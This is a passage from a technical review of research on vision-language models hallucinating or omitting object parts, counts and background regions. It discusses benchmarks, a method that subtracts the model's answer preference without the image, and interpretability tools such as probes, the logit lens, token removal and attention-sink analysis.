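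In their last experiment, Alzahrani and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token contributes when a model computes its next word. They measured it from the last token before the answer to the visual tokens covering the edited part. These visual tokens received 35.2% more attention when the answer was correct than when it was wrong in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 19.6% more in Gemma-3-4B.

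This could mean that the models fail because they attend too little to the part. But the difference between correct and wrong answers could also arise only because the comparison combines pictures with added and removed parts. Models make more errors on removals, where the marked area may contain little to attend to. Comparing correct and wrong answers separately for additions and removals would test this.

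The team also changed the attention directly. In selected attention heads (units that each compute their own weights), they multiplied the weight on the part's tokens by a factor $\alpha$ of 2 or 3 before rescaling all the weights to add up to 1. If these tokens originally received a share $A$ of the attention, their new share is

$$A' = \frac{\alpha A}{\alpha A + (1 - A)}.$$

With $A = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 3$, the share rises from 5% to about 13.6%. Some settings also blocked attention to the rest of the picture.

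Accuracy rose in all 14 open models, by 3.3 points on average. The gains ranged from 0.9 points for Gemma-4-31B to 5.8 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Since the method adds no new information, Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models already have some of the evidence they need but underuse it. That seems right for a few pictures, but 3.3 points is a small part of a 42-point drop. The average gain is also an upper limit, as they acknowledge, because they picked the best of 12 settings for each model after seeing the results. The method also requires the part's location, which doesn't come with a user's photograph.

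More attention to an object's parts doesn't always produce a correct count. Vo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five rings of an altered Audi logo and still answered "four". Studies of how models count internally may explain what happens between attending to the rings and giving the number.

### Fingers, wings and teeth in CDH-Bench

*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 pairs of normal and counterfactual images. In 100 pairs, the counterfactual image changes a count, such as a hand with six fingers, a chicken with six wings or a mouth with three rows of teeth. The rest change attributes or relations, such as a blue banana or a mouse hunting a cat. The table gives the multiple-choice results for the counting pairs only.

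| Model | Correct on normal images | Correct on counterfactual images | Share of errors that match the normal count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 79% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 96% | 75% | 67% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 88% | 71% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94% | 69% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 65% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 48% | 54% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93% | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 91% | 43% | 67% |

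Average accuracy fell from 88.5% to 62.1%, a smaller drop than in CounterCount. Models with similar scores can make different kinds of errors, as the last column shows. GPT-5.4 made 52 errors and Kimi K2.5 made 53, but Kimi answered with the normal count in 42 of them, compared with 28 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's other 24 errors look more like miscounting or confusion about the question.

Some of the questions are confusing. One asks what is unusual about the hands in a picture, and models get the same question for the normal picture, where nothing is unusual. The yes-or-no version has questions like "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?", and the correct answer for the counterfactual image is "no". A model that tends to answer "no" would do well on such images and worse on normal ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro fits this pattern, scoring 96% on the counterfactual counting images and 87% on the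 normal ones.

*CDH-Bench* uses the term "commonsense-driven hallucination" for cases where a model gives the normal answer despite clear evidence against it. In its published counting examples, the image has too many parts, so a model that gives the normal answer, such as five fingers for a six-fingered hand, omits a part rather than inventing one. The results don't separate images with added parts from those with removed parts, so they can't show how many of the errors were inventions.

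### Subtracting the answer a model prefers without the image

In July 2026, some of the same researchers proposed a way to correct such errors. Chen, Hu and Luo (2026), in *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence*, start from the observation that a model's wrong answers are often the ones it would prefer without seeing the image at all. Their method scores every answer option twice, with and without the image, using the probability that the model gives it. It then subtracts part of the score without the image:

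$$s_C(y) = \bar{s}_I(y) - \lambda\,\bar{s}_P(y).$$

Here $\bar{s}_I(y)$ is the score of answer $y$ with the image and $\bar{s}_P(y)$ is the score without it, each shifted so that the scores average zero across the options. The method sets $\lambda$ separately for each question, using a formula fitted to 70 pairs from *CDH-Bench*.

Suppose a picture shows a hand with six fingers, and $\lambda = 0.5$. These invented scores show how the correction works.

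| Answer | With the image | Without the image | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | −1.6 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| Five | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Six | 1.6 | −0.3 | 1.75 |
| Seven | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |

The correction changes the highest-scoring answer from "five" to "six". For a normal hand, "five" might score 3.5 with the image and "six" 0.5. The corrected scores would be 2.75 and 0.65, so the answer would remain "five". To limit new errors, the method replaces the original answer only when the new one scores higher by a large enough margin and the pattern of scores meets certain conditions.

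On the other 230 pairs, which cover all three kinds of anomaly, multiple-choice accuracy on counterfactual images rose from 66.5% to 74.3% for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 56.5% to 63.5% for the older LLaVA-1.6-34B. Accuracy on normal images changed by less than half a point. When Chen, Hu and Luo fitted the method without any counting questions and then tested it on counts, each model gained 10 points on the counterfactual images, a net gain of eight images out of 80. The correction seems to carry over to counts, though the size of the effect is uncertain with so few images.

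The gains on yes-or-no questions were larger but less reliable, at 22 to 24 points over all three kinds of anomaly. When the researchers put the abnormal claim first in the question, much of the gain disappeared or turned into a loss where the model had no consistent preference for the normal answer. Some of the original gain therefore came from correcting a preference for "yes" or "no".

The method corrects a good number of wrong counts, but a researcher who relied on POPE would conclude that it does nothing. It changed only 17 of 9,000 answers on POPE, correcting six wrong answers and making 11 right answers wrong.

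This correction method can't yet fix a caption that gives a three-legged dog four legs. It needs a fixed list of possible answers, which captioning doesn't provide, and the model's probability for each answer. Many commercial models also return only text, without these probabilities.

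## Looking for the internal causes of stuff and part errors

Subtracting a model's preference corrects some wrong answers but doesn't show where in the model they arise. Other researchers look for causes in the model's activations, the vectors it computes as it processes the image and produces an answer. Each token has one such vector at every layer of the language model. To find which activations accompany hallucinations, they compare right and wrong statements. This comparison depends on the same labels as the benchmarks.

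### Probes, the logit lens and blocking

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, to predict before a VLM generated any text whether it would hallucinate. They gave eight models 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, including POPE and AMBER, and a language model judged the answers. Probes on the last token of the question had an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.69 for probes on the visual encoder's output. Some of this accuracy may come from recognising the type of question, because the training and validation questions came from the same benchmarks. AMBER's labels include stuff, but *HALP* sorts the questions into objects, attributes, relationships and "other", so it gives no separate figure for hallucinated stuff or parts, such as grass or wheels.

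Labels from CHAIR can train a probe to miss invented stuff and parts. Suppose 200 of 1,000 captions invent a COCO thing, and another 150 invent only stuff or a part. CHAIR labels those 150 as free of hallucinations. A probe that correctly flagged all 350 would have a measured precision of 57%, while one that flagged only the invented things would score 100%. A researcher who chose a layer by these scores would pick one that is specific to things. If each word is labeled instead of each caption, most words for stuff and parts are left out of the training data. But CHAIR misreads some of them, such as the "seat" of a bicycle, which can enter the data as a hallucinated chair.

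The logit lens turns activations into words. A model normally chooses its next word by multiplying the last token's final vector by a matrix, which gives a score for every entry in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers and to those of visual tokens, so an image patch might yield "cat" or "red". Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tested this on LLaVA-1.5 with 170 COCO images of large objects. At the best layer for each image, an average of 23.7% of the patches on the object yielded the name of the object's COCO class. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was 6.5%.

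These percentages understate how many patches have a sensible reading. Some patches on a sweater yielded pieces of the words "diamond" and "cross", which described its pattern. Under COCO's classes, "ear" on a dog's ear would count as a failure, and "grass" beside the dog would not be scored. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) goes beyond class names and finds "plate", "white" and "round" on a plate from the middle layers onward, but it too samples tokens from inside annotated objects.

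A patch that yields no sensible word may still contain visual information. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that patches often yielded commas, articles and prepositions in late layers. After a component that the visual tokens shared with text was removed, the patches yielded words such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

In *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) found that the logit lens often works poorly on Qwen2.5-VL. They propose extra training that raises the probability of an object's name on tokens inside its box and lowers it elsewhere. Boxes are a poor fit for stuff, and the training can also suppress the names of parts. The probabilities for each token add up to 1, so pushing "cat" close to 1 leaves little for "ear", although Esmaeilkhani and Latecki write that training a patch towards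 "cat" does not suppress "cat ear". Training the patch on both words would avoid this, since the best result would then be a probability of one half for each.

Probes and the logit lens show what a researcher can read from the activations, which may differ from what the model uses. To test for a cause, researchers can replace visual tokens, block the attention between two groups of tokens, or switch off an attention head, and then check whether the answer changes.

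Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, looked for attention heads that help or harm a model's answers about objects, attributes and relationships. They blocked one head at a time by replacing its output with the average of the other heads in its layer. The helpful heads were mostly the same within each kind of question but differed between kinds, while the harmful heads overlapped more. So a head that helps a model recognise a dog may not help it recognise the grass under the dog or count the dog's legs. The harmful heads are better candidates for a shared cause of errors, but *V-SEAM* has no separate category for stuff or parts.

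### Removing a sky and a handle from a grid of tokens

LLaVA-1.5 resizes an image to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a 24 by 24 grid, giving 576 visual tokens that each cover a square 14 pixels wide. Suppose the top half of a picnic photograph is sky, and a mug's handle covers 0.3% of the image in a compact shape about 18 pixels wide.

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) removed every token that overlapped an object's mask by at least one pixel. The table applies their rule to the picnic.

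| | Sky | Handle |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the image | 50% | 0.3% |
| Area, measured in tokens | 288 | 1.7 |
| Tokens removed | 288 | 4 to 9, depending on its position |
| Share of the removed area that is sky or handle | 100% | 19% to 43% |

If the model stops reporting sky after this removal, its earlier answer depended on at least some of the 288 tokens. But the removal also destroyed half of the image, so the experiment needs a control. Removing 288 random tokens would be a weak control because about 144 sky tokens would remain, enough to recognise the sky. Removing the other half would remove the whole picnic. Removing the sky in steps would be more informative because it would show how many sky tokens the model needs to report sky. Testing one token at a time would be misleading because each would seem unimportant when the other 287 show much the same thing.

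Most of the area removed for the handle belongs to the mug and the table. If the model stops reporting a handle, it may have lost information about the handle or failed to recognise the mug. Removing the same number of tokens from another part of the mug would help distinguish these explanations. If the model still reports a handle, it may have inferred one from the mug, or information about the handle may have reached other tokens.

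Such spreading is likely because the visual encoder mixes information between patches before the language model receives them. Neo and colleagues replaced an object's visual tokens with an average token and asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe the image. When they replaced only the object's own tokens, 12.6 on average, the object disappeared from 33% of the descriptions that had mentioned it. When they also replaced the neighbouring tokens, for an average total of 33.4, it disappeared from 72%. Replacing 40 random tokens removed it from only 2%. For a handle that touches four tokens, including the neighbours would mean replacing 16 tokens, and the handle would cover about 11% of their area.

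Some models also receive the same region more than once. InternVL-3.5 processes a small version of the whole image together with enlarged sections of it. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed an object from only one of these views, the model's accuracy at naming it fell by 7 to 10 points, compared with 50 points when they removed it from both. Someone who removed a handle from only one view could therefore wrongly conclude that the model didn't need the handle.

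Results for whole objects may also reveal little about parts. Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled the tokens inside each object, so that an eye might end up below a mouth. All three models they tested named the objects about as accurately as before. The two LLaVA models also located them about as well, but InternVL's location score fell from 73% to 38%. A model can therefore name a dog when its parts are scrambled, so testing whether it finds the dog can't show how it arranges or counts the legs.

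Removing tokens has a more basic limit as a way to explain hallucinations, because a mug without a handle has no handle tokens to remove. Both teams also kept only images where the model stopped identifying the object once they covered or erased it. This filter makes sense for studying how models use visible evidence, but it discards cases where the model reports an object from context alone. A study of parts with the same filter would discard the MissingBench-Verified images where models still reported an erased part, which are the ones it should explain.

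The size limits are another obstacle because they would probably have excluded both the sky and the handle. Neo and colleagues chose objects that covered about 2–4% of the image, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues left out objects that were very small or dominated the image.

### Attention sinks in plain background

Attention maps, which show where a model attends as it writes each word, seem a natural way to study stuff. But some visual tokens receive a lot of attention whatever the word is. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, call these tokens visual attention sinks and find that most of them lie in the background. They identify a sink by very large values at a few fixed positions in its vector $x$. With $D$ for these positions and $n$ for the length of the vector, a token is a sink if

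$$\max_{d \in D} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k^2}} \ge 20.$$

Blocking the flow of information from the sinks to the text hardly changed the model's performance, while blocking the same number of random visual tokens clearly reduced it. A bright spot over the sky when a model writes "sky" is therefore weak evidence that the model is using the sky. A researcher should at least check whether the same spot is bright when the model writes "mug".

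The visual encoder also has sinks, which are tokens with unusually long vectors, often in plain background. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* that these tokens were nearly identical across 1,000 different images, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, and that removing them left average performance unchanged. They dispute earlier work suggesting that the tokens store information about the whole image. Neo and colleagues also found that removing tokens with long vectors changed none of LLaVA-1.5's yes-or-no answers about objects. If Fan and colleagues are right, a sink token in a patch of sky contains almost no information about the sky or the rest of the image, so any word it yields is meaningless as a description of that patch.

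Fan and colleagues estimate that about 40% of visual tokens have no content specific to the image. Besides the sinks, these include "dead" tokens, which receive little attention. *LatentLens* (2026) mentions an early observation that unreadable tokens often lay in inconspicuous background regions. In the picnic photograph, 40% is about 230 tokens. If they were all in the sky, only 58 of the sky's 288 tokens would carry information about it. Those may be enough to recognise a clear sky, but perhaps not to notice a thin cloud.

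Fan and colleagues conclude that these tokens can be removed without loss. They tested this on benchmarks for general questions, reading text, visual tasks and hallucination, but reported no separate result for stuff. They checked whether tokens had sensible readings by matching them against COCO's object labels, so "grass" on a lawn wouldn't have counted. Removing the tokens could make a model worse at describing backgrounds without affecting the reported scores.

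Kang and colleagues reduce hallucinations by moving attention from sinks to other visual tokens, in heads that focus on the image. This lowered $\text{CHAIR}_i$ from 14.7% to 13.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Since the attention also goes to any useful tokens in the sky or grass, the method might reduce invented stuff too, but CHAIR doesn't measure this.

### Reading object parts from visual tokens

In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to object parts. They used 567 images of people and six kinds of animal from PASCAL Panoptic Parts, with 2,840 part regions such as a cat's tail or a horse's hoof.

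For each part, they looked at the tokens that cover it and recorded how high its name ranked among all the entries in the model's vocabulary. They then kept the result from the best token. If the name has rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ entries, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\log r}{\log V}.$$

A name ranked first scores 100%, and one ranked eighth in a vocabulary of 32,000 scores about 80%. The two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and a similar model, BakLLaVA, averaged about 80% or more for part names, roughly the same as for the names of whole animals. Part names are therefore easy to read from these models.

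Takishita and colleagues then blocked attention between the part's tokens and the rest of the image. The tail's tokens could still exchange information with each other but could not take any from the rest of the cat.

| Where they blocked attention | Effect on the scores for parts |
|---|---|
| Language model only | Slightly lower |
| Visual encoder only | Lower, but much of the loss recovered in the language model |
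| Both | Large drop, though a few parts, such as a person's leg, remained easy to read |

Normally, the encoder supplies most of the context that makes a tail recognisable, and the language model adds little. When blocking deprives the encoder of that context, the language model can recover much of it from the surrounding tokens. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, blocking the last six of the encoder's 24 layers barely changed the final score, although the name of the part emerged at a later layer. Blocking 12 or more layers did lasting damage, and the smaller models recovered less. Takishita and colleagues conclude that the language model can compensate for weak visual features.

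This ability could also cause hallucinations. A language model that uses the rest of a cat to identify an indistinct tail might also report a tail when there isn't one. The study scored only parts known to be in each region, so it doesn't show whether this happens. "Tail" might rank almost as high on the cat's shoulder, or on a cat without a tail. Repeating the experiment on pictures with the tail edited out would show whether the model is recovering the part or guessing it.

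Other choices also make the high scores less general. Each animal or person filled at least 20% of the image, and the parts did not include wheels or handles. Keeping only the best token favours large parts, since a torso that covers 60 tokens has many more chances of a good reading than an eye that covers one. The results also show only what a researcher can read from the tokens, because Takishita and colleagues did not test whether blocking changed the models' answers about parts.

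### How models count dots and shapes

Experiments with simple images show some of the steps between a model attending to objects, such as the five rings of the altered Audi logo, and outputting a count.

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) made 100 pairs of images with different numbers of black dots, such as three and five, but otherwise the same layout. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one image, then copied some of the activations into a run on the other. If the answer changed from "three" to "five", the copied activations carried the count.

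Before layer 15, copying the image tokens had the strongest effect. Between layers 15 and 22, the count moved to the last token of the prompt, and copying that token had the greatest effect at layer 23. The correct number ranked first in the logit lens only in the last two layers, 27 and 28. *Getting to the Point* (2026) finds a similar two-stage pattern, with a sharper transition in models trained to point at objects before counting them.

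Che and colleagues classified 43 of the model's 784 attention heads (5.5%) as important for counting. Some heads in the middle layers move information from the image into words for numbers, and later heads combine it into an answer. They then trained the model on 8,000 images of dots and polygons, with extra training to focus its attention on the objects. Accuracy on realistic generated images rose from 73.5% to 84.8%, so at least some of what the model learned from the simple shapes carries over to ordinary objects.

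Unlike a set of dots, however, a dog's legs have a standard count. A model could miscount the altered logo for several reasons. It might never form a count of five, it might lose that count before producing text, or a preference for "four" might override the count in the last layers. Copying activations between the model's runs on pictures of a four-legged and a five-legged dog could show which of these happens. If the model answers "four" for both dogs, there is no change of answer to trace, so the experiment would have to measure how much each copied activation raises the score of "five" relative to "four".

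Models may also store the count in background patches rather than in patches on the objects. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) found the logit lens too noisy for numbers, so they copied a token's activations into a simple counting question and recorded the answer. In their largest images of geometric shapes, the correct number had a probability of 0.61 when the activations came from background patches and 0.42 when they came from patches on the shapes. In the smallest images, which had little free space, the probabilities were 0.44 for background patches and 0.48 for patches on the shapes.

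This complicates work on both parts and stuff. After the tokens on a dog's legs are removed, the grass tokens might still encode the number of legs, and a token in the grass might contain information about the dog. Neo and colleagues also found numbers in background patches, but removing those patches did not change the model's description. A number that a researcher can read from a patch may therefore have no effect on the model's answer.

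The same caution applies to probes. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* reports that when Go boards held more pieces than in training, the models failed to count them, but simple probes could read the number from the visual features. This fits Vo and colleagues' finding that a small model's encoder distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals. But Che and colleagues point out that with simple synthetic images, a probe can reach over 99% accuracy before the VLM has processed the image. A probe on a Go board could succeed by measuring how much of the board the pieces cover, without separating one piece from another.

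### A missing test of invented stuff and parts

No published study appears to have tested whether a cause of hallucinated COCO things also produces invented stuff or parts. Takishita and colleagues blocked attention only to parts that were in the picture. CounterCount's attention experiment changed answers about edited parts, but its results combine parts that models invented with parts they omitted.

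Researchers could run a direct test by switching off attention heads that have been linked to hallucinated things using CHAIR's labels. They would then have the model caption images with checked labels for things, stuff and parts, and measure the three hallucination rates separately. Switching off the same number of random heads would provide a control. If only the rate for things fell, the heads would be specific to things. If all three fell, the heads might be a common cause, or the model might just be describing less. The researchers would therefore also need to count correct mentions of things, stuff and parts.
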